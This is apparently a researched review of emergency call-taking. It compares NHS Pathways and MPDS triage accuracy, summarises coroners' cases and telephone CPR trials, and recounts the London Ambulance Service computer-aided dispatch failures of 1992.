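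An earlier study at the same centre found that call-takers recognised 77% of strokes, but only 16% of the patients they suspected of stroke had one. The interviews cannot show how many of those false alarms came from following the protocol too literally. Dizziness and confusion are hard to interpret by telephone under any protocol, and the 15 people interviewed were volunteers with a median of two years in the job.

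### How NHS Pathways works

NHS Pathways has been in use since 2005. The Department of Health and Social Care owns it and NHS England runs it, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device*. All centres for 111, the urgent medical advice number, use it, as do more than half of England's 999 services. NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a letter to a coroner about Roman Barr, reports over 2.5 million assessments a month, including those done online or face to face. A panel hosted by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges oversees the safety of its results.

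The algorithm starts with immediate threats to life and then moves to less urgent problems, ruling out serious causes without trying to reach a diagnosis. Another letter with the same title, NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), concerns the death of Kenneth Cully and sets out the questions about bleeding. The call-taker asks whether there has been any bleeding, and then whether it has been heavy in the past two hours. On-screen notes explain that heavy bleeding may spurt or soak through a towel, and that for an adult it means about a mugful. If an adult has lost two mugfuls or more and blood is spurting from a wound, the algorithm assigns a category 2 ambulance.

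When an answer is unclear, call-takers use these notes to make up further questions, a practice NHS England calls fundamental to the method. If the answer is still unclear, they must bring in a clinician, and a service's licence requires it to have one available at all times. The software changes about every 12 weeks, training on each new version is compulsory, and services audit calls monthly.

Deakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance telephone triage using 'NHS Pathways' to identify adult cardiac arrest*, tested the system on a year of 999 calls to one ambulance service, 469,400 in all. Crews found 3,119 cardiac arrests, and call-takers using NHS Pathways had not initially classified 753 of them as such, so sensitivity was 75.9%. Specificity was 98.6%, but only 26.8% of the suspected arrests were real, which meant nearly 6,500 false alarms in the year, or about 18 a day. They also estimate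 that British services miss some 7,500 treatable arrests a year, but this figure applies the NHS Pathways miss rate to the whole country, and only six of the 12 ambulance services used the system.

Watkins, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, found a similar sensitivity, 72.8%, at a service that used MPDS. Of the arrests suspected there, 64% were real. That figure is not directly comparable with 26.8%, because the researchers counted only patients whom crews took to one hospital and so left out false alarms in which the patient stayed at home. Gibson, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of the accuracy of call-handler recognition of cardiac arrest*, compared the two systems directly. They presented the work at a conference, but the university's repository lists it as unpublished.

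### Coroners' findings on telephone triage

Three-year-old Theo Tuikubulau died of sepsis in July 2022. In the preceding days his mother had called both 999 and 111, and had said his lips were slightly blue and he was fighting for every breath. Wiltshire (2026) reports in *Theo Tuikubulau* that MPDS, which Devon's 999 service used, put this description in category 1, while NHS Pathways, which its 111 service used, put it in category 2. NHS England had told Wiltshire in 2025 that NHS Pathways did not specifically check for blue lips or skin in children under five.

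In its reply to the coroner's report, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), NHS England concluded that neither system needed to change. It argued that giving category 1 to every patient with any blueness would delay help for the sickest, and that both systems would put a child like Theo in category 1 because he was also drifting in and out of consciousness. When the coroner asked how this fitted the evidence at the inquest, NHS England explained in its *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) that call-takers should treat a child under five in that state as unconscious. Test calls then produced category 1 in both systems.

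The agreement therefore depends on the call-taker recording the child as unconscious. If a toddler is awake and struggling to breathe, MPDS gives category 1 straight away. NHS Pathways can give category 1 or 2, depending on the answers to a few more questions, so the inconsistency that Wiltshire identified remains for these children.

Roman Barr, aged 22, died after an asthma attack in December 2023. The call-taker asked his father whether Roman was "a deathly colour", which is how NHS Pathways checks for shock. His father did not understand the question and explained that his son had darker skin. Roman's lips were bluish, but the call-taker did not ask about them. He was put in category 2, no ambulance was available for several hours, and his heart stopped while his family were driving him to hospital. Lee (2026), in *Roman Barr*, found that clearer wording would probably have put him in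 category 1, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him.

Those responsible for NHS Pathways did not accept a review's recommendation to change the question. NHS England replied that it had revised the question in 2020 to work better for darker skin and had added training on the subject in 2021. After Roman's death, it lowered the threshold for category 1 in asthma, so that either signs of shock or an altered mental state is now enough. That should help some patients, but the check for shock still depends on the question that Roman's father could not follow.

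Other cases concerned what call-takers did beyond following the script. NHS England (2025) describes a 111 call in which a child's laboured breathing was audible. The call-taker arranged an urgent GP callback but should have brought in a clinician immediately. The training motto for such cases is "If in doubt, shout." Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Drew Greaves Pimblett Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026) calls the lack of probing questions in another call a missed opportunity and asks for more guidance on probing. The coroner did not find that better questioning would have prevented the death.

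A coroner can also raise a concern about the wrong part of the system. After Kenneth Cully bled to death in September 2025, Harris (2026) wrote to NHS Pathways in *Kenneth Cully* because its script did not ask whether a bleed was under control. But the call had gone through MPDS, because Welsh call-takers were answering for Yorkshire. NHS England replied that either system would have assigned category 2 and that high demand had delayed the ambulance by 1 hour and 20 minutes.

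HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 coroners' reports since 2015 that raised concerns about NHS Pathways. These reports can expose a badly worded question that average accuracy figures would hide, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because coroners investigate deaths and do not see the calls in which the same question worked.

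### Police and fire calls

A police call-taker's judgement can affect what officers expect to find. Gillooly (2022) tested this in *Lights and Sirens*, relying on the fact that American 911 centres assign calls to call-takers almost at random. Over many calls, each call-taker should get a similar mix of emergencies, so if one rates far more calls as dangerous, the difference probably lies in the call-taker. Gillooly found that a call-taker's "alarmist" response primed officers' perceptions at the scene.

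In an earlier article, Gillooly examined the 911 call that led to the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. and divided risk appraisal into three tasks: extracting information from the caller, interpreting it and classifying it. If a caller sees a man forcing a front door, for example, the call-taker can ask whether he might live there, but must then decide how much weight to give the caller's doubts and choose a label such as "burglary in progress". If the label leaves out the doubt, the officers may never hear about it.

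In its summary of the research, the Council on Criminal Justice (2024) warns that call-takers who habitually see high risk could prime officers to use force, while those who underestimate risk could leave officers unprepared. Over-triage in police work can therefore endanger the person the police are sent to, as well as waste a response. Transform911's *Transforming 911 Report* describes scripts and questionnaires as a guard against both errors, but very little published research examines how accurately police protocols sort calls, and even less examines fire protocols.

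Such research would also need a reference standard. Officers' accounts of how dangerous the scene was are the obvious choice for police calls, but Gillooly's finding means that these accounts partly reflect the call-taker's judgement, so a call-taker who exaggerated the danger could appear to have been right. The Swedish ambulance study has a milder form of the same problem, because crews knew the priority before they assessed the patient. For fire calls, crews can at least check whether anything was burning.

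### Why the systems cannot be ranked

In practice, scripts and judgement are hard to separate. Oslo's nurses were free to use their judgement but often followed the list anyway. Call-takers using NHS Pathways follow a script but must recognise when an answer needs probing. Even the fuller MPDS script leaves room for error in interpretation. In the English study by Watkins and colleagues, callers described an unconscious patient with absent or abnormal breathing in 79.8% of cardiac arrests, while call-takers coded 72.8% as arrests, though this difference could be due to chance.

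Accuracy figures do not favour either approach. Larribau and colleagues compared their results with those of Dami and colleagues and of the Perth study of MPDS:

| Service | Protocol | Patients seriously ill | Sensitivity | Specificity | Over-triage, as a share of urgent dispatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Mixed | 21% | 87.5% | 47.3% | 69% |
| Dami and colleagues' Swiss service | Criteria-based | 14% | 86.0% | 48.0% | 78% |
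| Perth | MPDS | 3.3% | 93.3% | 48.7% | 94% |

Over-triage is lowest in Geneva and highest in Perth, mainly because fewer of Perth's patients were seriously ill. Specificity is almost the same in all three, so over-triage is not a safe basis for ranking them. Sensitivity is no safer, because Perth used a different reference standard. Bohm and Kurland call for common reporting standards for this reason.

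The choice of cut-off can matter even more. Torlén Wennlund and colleagues counted only the top dispatch priority as an urgent dispatch, and only patients in the crews' two highest categories as needing one. An earlier Swedish study of the same protocol counted the top two priorities and the crews' top three categories, and reported a sensitivity of 94.5%. Applying the earlier study's cut-offs to the 2015 calls that call-takers handled alone raises their sensitivity from 54.6% to 95.4% and cuts specificity from 67.3% to 9.9%. Sweden's call-takers therefore look far worse than Geneva's at recognising urgent patients under the first set of cut-offs, but better under the second.

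## Pre-arrival instructions: the case of telephone CPR

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) means pressing rhythmically on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, with or without breaths into the mouth, so that some blood keeps reaching the brain. In telephone CPR, a call-taker tells a bystander how to do this. The call-taker has to recognise the cardiac arrest, get the caller started, and keep the caller pressing in the right place, hard enough and fast enough.

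The American Heart Association estimates that about 41% of adults who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital receive CPR before the ambulance arrives, and that early CPR could double or triple the chance of survival. *The interaction effect of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and dispatcher CPR* (Sohn, Cho and Cho, 2022) reports a smaller difference in outcomes among 13,864 patients in a Korean registry. Of those without bystander CPR, 6.5% recovered with good brain function, compared with 9.9% of those who received standard CPR and 9.6% of those who received compressions only. Registry figures like these cannot isolate the effect of CPR, because patients who collapse in front of a willing bystander also tend to get an ambulance sooner.

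### Why "is he breathing?" misleads

For a while after the heart stops, the oxygen-starved brainstem can trigger slow, irregular gasps that move little air. Doctors call this agonal breathing, and a patient breathing this way needs compressions at once. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which assesses resuscitation research for guideline writers. It reports that agonal breathing occurs in 30% to 60% of arrests. Callers describe it as gasping, snoring or weak breathing, and both callers and call-takers often mistake it for normal breathing.

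A caller watching a man in cardiac arrest gasp every ten seconds can truthfully answer yes to "Is he breathing?" Asking whether he is breathing normally is better, but the caller may not know what counts as normal in an unconscious person. Even call-takers in one Norwegian study used different definitions of normal breathing. Missing a cardiac arrest because of these gasps, called agonal breathing, is especially harmful because patients who have them survive more often than other arrest patients and so tend to have the most to gain from CPR.

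Seizures cause a similar problem. Callers describe something like a seizure in 4% to 12% of cardiac arrest calls, and these patients also survive more often than other cardiac arrest patients. But only about 2% of calls about seizures turn out to be arrests, so a call-taker who gave CPR instructions on every such call would almost always be wrong.

Several services have changed how they check breathing:

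- One had callers count breaths aloud and hold the phone to the patient's mouth if they answered yes or were unsure. Recognition rose from 72% of arrests to 81%.
- Services in France and Singapore ask the caller to put a hand on the patient's abdomen and feel for movement. Studies of this method report recognition of 61% to 93%.
- A Japanese protocol counts weak breathing, weak snoring and "not sure" as abnormal. Among unresponsive patients it had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 50%.
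- American researchers calculated what would happen if call-takers dropped the breathing question and treated every unconscious patient as an arrest. They would recognise all arrests instead of 90%, but three times as many people who were not in arrest would get an arrest response.

None of these results comes from a randomised comparison of protocols. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found only one randomised trial of any method for improving recognition, and it tested automatic alerts.

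### What recognition rates measure

*Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 16 studies covering 6,955 arrests. Median sensitivity was 73.9%, close to the figures for NHS Pathways and MPDS in the two English studies, but individual results ranged from 14.1% to 96.9%.

Part of this range comes from different definitions of recognition. Six studies counted an arrest as recognised only if the call received the right dispatch code. Others looked for particular words on the recording or an offer of CPR instructions. One counted arrests to which the centre had sent two ambulances, and three gave no definition. If a call-taker codes a patient as "unconscious" but tells the caller to start compressions, a study based on codes would record a miss, while one based on instructions would record a success.

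The studies also excluded different patients. Some left out arrests that nobody saw, some left out calls from people who were not with the patient, and some left out patients who were not in cardiac arrest at the time of the call. The number of arrests analysed ranged from 6.1 to 129.3 per 100,000 inhabitants a year, probably a far wider range than true differences in the frequency of cardiac arrest could explain. Viereck and colleagues judged 13 of the 16 studies to be at high risk of bias in how they selected patients. They decided not to pool the results because an average of such different measurements would not describe any real service.

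Definitions don't explain all of the variation, because the lowest figure, from Italy, and the highest, from Taiwan, both came from studies that relied on dispatch codes. The Italian centre was the only one in the review with no decision tool, which fits the view that protocols help, though one centre is weak evidence. Only seven studies allowed a calculation of positive predictive value, with a median of 67.4%, so it is impossible to tell whether high sensitivity in the other nine came with many false alarms. A later review, which Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite, put sensitivity at 79%, with a range of 46% to 98%.

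### How a fixed order of questions can preserve a wrong answer

*A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examines an English service where call-takers ask whether the patient is breathing, whether the patient is awake and whether the breathing is noisy before they open MPDS. They aim to send an ambulance to the sickest patients within 30 seconds, and an evaluation found that the questions identified 75% of these patients in that time. The script may not return to breathing or consciousness later.

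Kirby and colleagues analysed the openings of 38 calls from 2018 and 2019 about patients who were alive when the call began but went into cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. In half the calls, the caller tried to explain what had happened while the call-taker was still working through the opening questions. One call-taker asked whether a woman was breathing normally. After a pause, the caller said "yes, well" and began to explain that the woman had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. "Well" at this point often signals that the answer is not a simple yes, but the call-taker had a usable answer and cut in to ask whether the woman was awake.

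Asking again can get a better answer. In another call, a man gave an answer that sounded like no, then said yes when the call-taker checked. When the call-taker asked a third time, the man admitted he didn't know, because the patient was inside a pub and he was outside.

The study cannot show how often this causes a missed arrest. Kirby and colleagues chose some of the calls because the triage seemed poor or the case was unusual, and they left out five calls with possible agonal breathing. The patients they studied were not yet in arrest, so a "yes" may have been correct when the caller gave it. But a correct "yes" can become wrong within minutes if the patient is deteriorating, and a script that has the dispatcher check breathing only once will not detect the change.

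Kirby and colleagues suggest that call-takers begin by briefly explaining that they need quick answers to some questions. Training may also help. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that recognition at a Danish centre rose from 82% to 93% after it trained its call-takers to use their protocol strictly on every call. According to Kirby and colleagues, however, call-takers did not ask the essential questions any sooner after the same programme.

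Some obstacles have little to do with the script. Cardiac arrest is harder to recognize when the caller is not with the patient, speaks little of the call-taker's language, or offers a mistaken diagnosis instead of describing signs. Distress can also be an obstacle, but in a Taiwanese study only 8.4% of callers were too upset to cooperate at first, and they started compressions quickly once the call-taker had calmed them.

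### Compressions with or without breaths

Standard CPR alternates compressions with breaths into the patient's mouth. Breaths are hard to teach by telephone, and the patient gets no compressions while the call-taker explains how to give breaths. When a heart stops suddenly, the blood still contains oxygen, so circulating the blood may matter more at first than adding oxygen. Three randomised trials compared instructions for compressions alone with instructions for compressions and breaths.

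Hallstrom, Cobb and colleagues (2000), in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation*, ran the first trial, in Seattle. Instructions for compressions alone took 1.4 minutes less to give, and call-takers finished them in 81% of cases, compared with 62% when the instructions included breaths. The main reason for not finishing was that the crew had arrived, after an average of only four minutes, according to a commentary by Venn. Callers also gave up because of complexity in 7.2% of cases when the instructions included breaths, compared with 2.9% when they did not.

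*CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing* (Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger trial in London and two counties of Washington State. Once a caller agreed to help, the call-taker opened a sealed envelope containing one of two sets of instructions. One set was for 50 compressions in a row, and the other was for two breaths followed by cycles of 15 compressions and two breaths.

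Svensson and colleagues ran the third trial at 18 Swedish centres and published it in 2010. They included only arrests that someone had witnessed and excluded callers who already knew standard CPR.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Survival with compressions only | Survival with breaths as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2000 | 520 | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| London and Washington State, 2010 | 1,941 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
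| Sweden, 2010 | 1,276 | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Survival means leaving hospital alive in the first two trials and being alive after 30 days in the Swedish one. Chance could explain the difference in any one of these trials. If the two kinds of instruction were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still occur in 18% of trials like the Seattle one, 31% of trials like the second and 29% of trials like the Swedish one.

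All three differences nevertheless favour compressions alone. Simply adding the patients together gives survival of about 11.5% with compressions only and 9.5% with breaths, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The trials were too small to confirm or rule out a difference of two percentage points. Svensson and colleagues planned for 2,213 patients in each group, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018). They later reduced the target to 1,000, and analysed 620 in one group and 656 in the other. The university's reviewers still prefer compressions alone, because they are easier to learn and survival was no worse. HCN's *Bystander sCPR and Chest Compression-Only CPR Yield Similar Outcomes in OHCA* summarises a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between the two methods across 13 observational studies and five trials, covering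 232,655 arrests.

Rea and colleagues recorded how far each caller got through the instructions. With compression-only instructions, 80.5% of patients received compressions, compared with 72.7% when the instructions included breaths. Most of the gap arose at the breathing step. Of the 960 patients in the group with breaths, 46 had callers who heard how to give breaths but gave none, and another 49 received breaths but no compressions. In these cases, about one in ten, the caller did not get as far as compressions.

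The best instructions may depend on why the heart stopped. In the trial by Rea and colleagues, 15.5% of patients whose arrest began in the heart survived with compressions alone, compared with 12.3% with compressions and breaths. When the arrest had another cause, such as breathing problems or an overdose, survival was higher with breaths included (7.2%, compared with 5.0%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern fits the physiology, because someone who has stopped breathing has already used up much of the oxygen in the blood.

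The same reasoning applies to children, whose arrests more often begin with a lack of oxygen. *Dispatcher-assisted conventional cardiopulmonary resuscitation and outcomes for pediatric out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (Goto, Maeda and colleagues, 2021) covers 8,172 Japanese children who received CPR under a call-taker's instructions. Those who got breaths as well as compressions were more likely to survive with good brain function. The study was not randomised, so bystanders who gave both may have differed in other ways from those who gave only compressions.

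ILCOR recommends compression-only instructions for adults (Goto, Funada and colleagues, 2021, *Dispatcher instructions for bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and neurologically intact survival*). In its evidence table, ILCOR says the balance of effects "probably favors" them, citing the difficulty bystanders have in alternating compressions and breaths and the harm that interrupting compressions may do. ILCOR (2025) reviewed the evidence on compression-only CPR again for its latest consensus.

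Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines*, which draw on the European guidelines of 2025, advise ambulance services to train call-takers in recognising cardiac arrest and in telephone CPR. The guidelines tell the public to ring 999 as soon as they find someone unresponsive. A bystander who follows this advice may not have checked the patient's breathing before the call connects, so the call-taker will be responsible for more of that check.

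None of this settles what dispatchers should tell a caller who has already learned to give breaths. Veeva's *Compression only CPR versus standard CPR in out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a trial registry entry, describes a Swedish randomised trial designed to test whether compressions alone are at least as good for the patient as standard CPR when the caller has this training.

### What callers do with the instructions

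Rea and colleagues could tell from the recordings whether a caller had started compressions, but not whether they were deep enough. Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues (2025), in *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, measured compression depth with a manikin. Six untrained volunteers near Valencia, Spain, aged 21 to 77, rang 112 from home as if the manikin were a person in cardiac arrest. The five nurses and one doctor who answered thought the calls were real. They had no structured protocol and relied mainly on their clinical knowledge.

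| Part of the task | Callers told to do it | Callers who did it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lay the patient face up | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Put hands on the centre of the chest | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Press 100 to 120 times a minute | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Press 5 to 6 cm deep | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Callers performed the simple physical step well but the technical ones badly. Four of the six interrupted their compressions, and no call-taker asked for a defibrillator, a device that can shock some stopped hearts back into rhythm. The heart refills when the chest is released, but deeper compressions tended to come with less complete release, so correcting one fault may introduce another.

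Each of the six callers accounts for about 17 percentage points of every result, so the study can show which errors occur but not how often. It also cannot explain why some callers pressed too lightly. Older callers did so more, but the three women averaged about 60 and the three men about 22, so the effects of age and sex cannot be separated.

Some of these faults would be easier to correct if the call-taker could see the patient. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a meta-analysis, found that callers in simulations pressed an average of 107.8 times a minute with video instructions and 91.3 times with audio instructions. Only the video rate is within the recommended range. In the two clinical studies it included, 22.3% of patients survived to leave hospital after video instructions and 10.7% after audio instructions. Video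 may not account for all of that difference, because a bystander who is alone can hardly film and press at the same time, so calls with video are more likely to have a second helper on the scene.

### The Danish trial of video streaming

*Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls* (Gude, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of live video in all kinds of emergency calls, covering 18,745 calls in the Central Denmark Region over four months in 2023. The researchers mostly paired call-takers with similar records, then randomly assigned one of each pair to use video. Ten call-takers used video and ten used only the telephone. The phone system sent each call to whoever had been free the longest, so callers could not choose who answered.

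A call-taker in the video group first checked whether the patient was conscious, then sent a text message with a link that opened the caller's phone camera. For a cardiac arrest, the call-taker sent the ambulance before starting the video, and skipped the video if the caller was alone.

| Outcome | Video group | Telephone group |
|---|---|---|
| Calls given the highest urgency | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| Mean time from call to dispatch | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
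| Ambulance journeys with the same urgency to and from the scene | 47.4% | 43.5% |
| Patients not sent an ambulance who entered hospital within 24 hours | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Call-takers who could see the patient on video sent fewer ambulances at the highest urgency, and the patients they sent no ambulance to were less likely to need hospital within a day. This suggests that the video helped them identify patients who could safely wait. Deaths did not increase, although the margin of error allows for up to four extra deaths per 1,000 calls.

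The main result is less secure than the total of 18,745 calls suggests, because the comparison depends on 20 call-takers, each with habits that affect hundreds of calls. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in top-urgency responses runs from 0.0 to 10.1 percentage points. Video calls took longer, so the video group answered fewer calls (8,124, compared with 10,621), probably with a smaller share at busy times. Gude and colleagues acknowledge that this could have distorted the comparison.

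Call-takers got video in 45.6% of the calls in the video group, tried and failed in 18.9%, and did not try in the rest. Their most common reason for not trying was difficulty communicating, including language barriers, followed by the caller not being with the patient. Spoken questions also work badly in these calls, so video is often unavailable in the calls where it would help most.

The trial tested triage and did not measure CPR quality, so it provides no evidence about whether call-takers can improve compressions by watching them.

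### Choking, bleeding, childbirth and overdose

Call-takers also give instructions for other emergencies, but the CPR trials offer only indirect guidance on these. Rea and colleagues, for example, told call-takers to exclude arrests caused by choking, and did not test instructions for patients whose hearts were still beating.

Instructions for choking have recently changed in the United States. According to AHCA/NCAL's *AHA Releases Guideline Updates for CPR and Emergency Cardiovascular Care*, helpers should now begin with five back blows, then alternate five abdominal thrusts with five back blows until the object comes out or the person stops responding. A call centre with an older script could therefore give out-of-date advice even if its call-takers read it correctly. Video may be practical in these calls, as Gude and colleagues report that call-takers established it in 61.1% of calls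 about a blocked airway.

The same update puts more emphasis on the rapid use of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdose. The call-taker has to find out whether the caller has any, as with aspirin for chest pain. Opioids kill by stopping breathing, so overdose is another case where compression-only instructions may leave out rescue breaths the patient needs. The trial by Rea and colleagues included 133 arrests from overdose, but the report combines them with arrests from other non-cardiac causes and gives no separate result for overdose.

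For heavy bleeding, the basic instruction is to press firmly on the wound and keep pressing. The caller can usually see whether the bleeding slows, so poor pressure is easier to correct than shallow chest compressions, which are hard to see. In childbirth, the call-taker tells the caller to support the baby without pulling, then dry it and keep it warm. Most births go well without any instruction, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the advice helped. Researchers running a trial would learn more from recording what callers did than from counting deaths.

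### Wrong, late and misunderstood instructions

An instruction is wrong if a caller who follows it perfectly still does the wrong thing for the patient. One example is telling a caller to leave a gasping patient on his side and wait for the ambulance. Doctors can check a fixed script for such errors in advance, but they can't do this for instructions that a language model writes during the call.

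Compressions for someone who is not in arrest are harder to classify. In the trial by Rea and colleagues, call-takers opened 5,525 envelopes, and crews found that 37% of the patients they could check were not in cardiac arrest. The instruction was wrong by the crew's findings, but services deliberately accept many such errors because needless compressions usually do far less harm than a missed arrest. A reviewer should therefore ask separately whether the patient needed the instruction and whether the call-taker was right to give it on the information available.

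A correct instruction can also come too late. The chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% with each minute without CPR, according to research cited by Caplliure-Llopis and colleagues. In their simulation, the fastest caller began compressions after a minute and a half, while two took more than five minutes. In one of the two slow calls, most of the delay came before anyone recognised the arrest, at 3 minutes 48 seconds. In the other, recognition took less than a minute and a half, but compressions began more than four minutes later. Faster recognition would have helped the first patient much more than the second. A service needs to record the times of recognition, first instruction and first compression, not just the total, to find out where its delays occur.

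Even a correct and prompt instruction can fail if the caller misunderstands it. All six Spanish call-takers told the caller to press on the centre of the chest, but half the callers put their hands in the wrong place. A transcript of those calls would not reveal the error. Having the caller count aloud, as Rea and colleagues did, lets the call-taker hear the pace of compressions but not judge their depth or the position of the hands. Checking those requires a camera, a second bystander or, in training, a manikin with sensors.

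If a caller answers yes to "is he breathing?" because the patient is gasping, the call-taker may reasonably choose the wrong instruction, and the service may later record the case as a late start to CPR. A compliance score would not show the cause, because the call-taker asked the scripted question and acted correctly on the answer.

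## Errors in computer-aided dispatch: London in 1992 and 2017

To send an ambulance, a dispatcher has to know where the patient is and which vehicles are free, and usually gets both from the CAD system. The London Ambulance Service had two well-documented CAD failures, in 1992 and 2017. The main source for the first is the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written by an ambulance chief executive, a computer auditor and an industrial conciliator.

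In 1990 the London Ambulance Service still used paper forms to dispatch ambulances. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the location in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague collected the forms, looked for duplicates and passed each one to an allocator, who chose an ambulance from notes on where the vehicles were. Another colleague then telephoned the ambulance station or passed the order to a radio operator. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process.

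The service abandoned its first attempt at a computer system that autumn, after tests showed that it could not handle the load. Managers then specified a more ambitious system, in which the computer would propose the nearest suitable ambulance and the call-taker would send it. A human allocator would step in only if no vehicle was within 11 minutes. No other British emergency service had automated dispatch to that extent. Managers wanted the whole system working by 8 January 1992 and told bidders that the date was not negotiable, although most bidders had raised concerns about it. Such projects usually took about 18 months, according to the minutes of a project meeting in June 1991. That August, managers signed a contract with the lowest bidder, Systems Options, a small company with no experience of similar systems.

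The software was unfinished at the deadline, so the service introduced it in parts. The trials exposed many faults. Because of an error in a formula, the software failed to identify every 53rd vehicle. Radio channels became overloaded at shift changes, which delayed updates from crews. One patient got no ambulance because a printer was off and the incident disappeared from its memory. Programmers also changed code that had already passed its tests, at users' request and without telling the project team. By 26 October 1992 staff had filed 1,513 problem reports. 81 were still open, including two in a category for faults that would stop the system from working in real use.

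### 26 and 27 October 1992

At 07:00 on Monday 26 October, the service switched to the full system. The software was the same as in the preceding weeks, but staff now worked with it in a completely different way.

| | Before 26 October | From 07:00 on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Records | On screen, with printed copies | On screen only |
| Choice of ambulance | Allocators could override the computer | Staff used only the computer's proposals, and some call-takers could accept them directly |
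| Area | Three separate divisions | All of London |
| Seating | Allocators worked alongside radio operators | Allocators sat apart from radio operators |

The computer based its proposals on records of where each ambulance was and whether its crew was free. A tracking system supplied the positions, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. A record became wrong if a crew forgot to press a button, if a signal did not get through, or if a crew took a different vehicle from the one it had logged on to. Before the switch, allocators corrected such errors by hand, with the help of paper records and the radio operator beside them. Afterwards, they found it much harder to notice or correct errors.

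Early in the morning there were few calls and staff kept up. As calls increased, so did the number of wrong records, and the consequences began to reinforce each other:

1. The computer sent several ambulances to some incidents and a distant ambulance to others. This left fewer vehicles for the next patient.
2. With few vehicles nearby, the software had to consider more distant ones. Calculating longer journeys took more processing, so proposals appeared more slowly.
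3. If a crew's status did not change in the expected order, the software put the incident back on the waiting list even when an ambulance had already dealt with it. The software also produced exception messages, which staff had to resolve by hand. Unresolved messages generated more messages.
4. The growing lists slowed the computer further. Entries scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could easily miss them. At one stage staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.
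5. People who were still waiting rang again. The software did not recognise all the duplicate calls, and there were too few call-takers. On 26 October the average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at about 10 minutes.
6. Crews became frustrated by the delays and by the public's reaction to them. This may have made them more likely to press buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which made the records worse still.

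Managers had also told crews to use voice radio as little as possible. This helped more of the computer's electronic orders get through, but crews and control staff could no longer use the radio to sort out wrong or duplicate assignments.

The government at first blamed demand, and the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament in October that there had been too many calls. In February she conceded that this was "not strictly accurate", according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates. On both days the service had carried fewer patients than its October average. The inquiry team estimated that calls were only 6% above average after adjusting for the extra repeat calls. Managers blamed crews for deliberately misusing the equipment. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of this and concluded that it could have been at most one of many causes.

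The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry also concluded that the computer "did not fail in a technical sense" on those two days. It was sometimes unacceptably slow, but overall it did what its designers had intended. The inquiry blamed a design that needed almost perfect information about every vehicle, and working arrangements that made errors hard to correct. The software had known bugs and sometimes overlooked the nearest ambulance, so this verdict is a little generous. But the inquiry team believed that wrong vehicle records caused most of the bad assignments. The weeks before the switch support this view, since the same software had given a usable, if uneven, service while staff could overrule it.

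### The crash of 4 November

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to a mixture of computer and paper. Call-takers entered calls on the computer and printed them out, staff contacted the nearest ambulance station to choose a vehicle, and the computer transmitted the order. The service also put more call-takers on each shift, so the change of method was not the only cause of the recovery.

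This arrangement worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2am on 4 November the computer slowed down and then stopped, and restarting the workstations did not help. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in a piece of code that used a little of the server's memory each time the computer sent out a vehicle and never released it, so the server eventually ran out of memory.

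A second server should have taken over, but Systems Options had set up the automatic changeover only for the paperless system. The service was now using printers, which it had added in January as a stopgap, and nobody had tested what would happen to this setup if the main server failed. Staff checked the voice tapes to make sure they had not lost any calls, then continued entirely on paper. There were few calls at that hour, so patients suffered little disruption.

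The inquiry team thought ordinary testing would probably not have found the memory fault. That is a good reason to test the backup, because a service can check whether a second server takes over without knowing what will stop the first one. The crash did much less damage than the two days in October when the computer kept running. It happened at a quiet time, and staff had an obvious reason to turn to paper once the computer had stopped. In October the computer kept producing proposals, many of them wrong, and staff had no paper records to check them against.

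### The reported deaths

The press reported that the October breakdown might have led to 20 deaths. The National Union of Public Employees said the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry rejected these claims. Coroners had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991, and the inquiry team was told that no coroner had blamed it for a death. The team asked the media to make clear that no coroner had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death.

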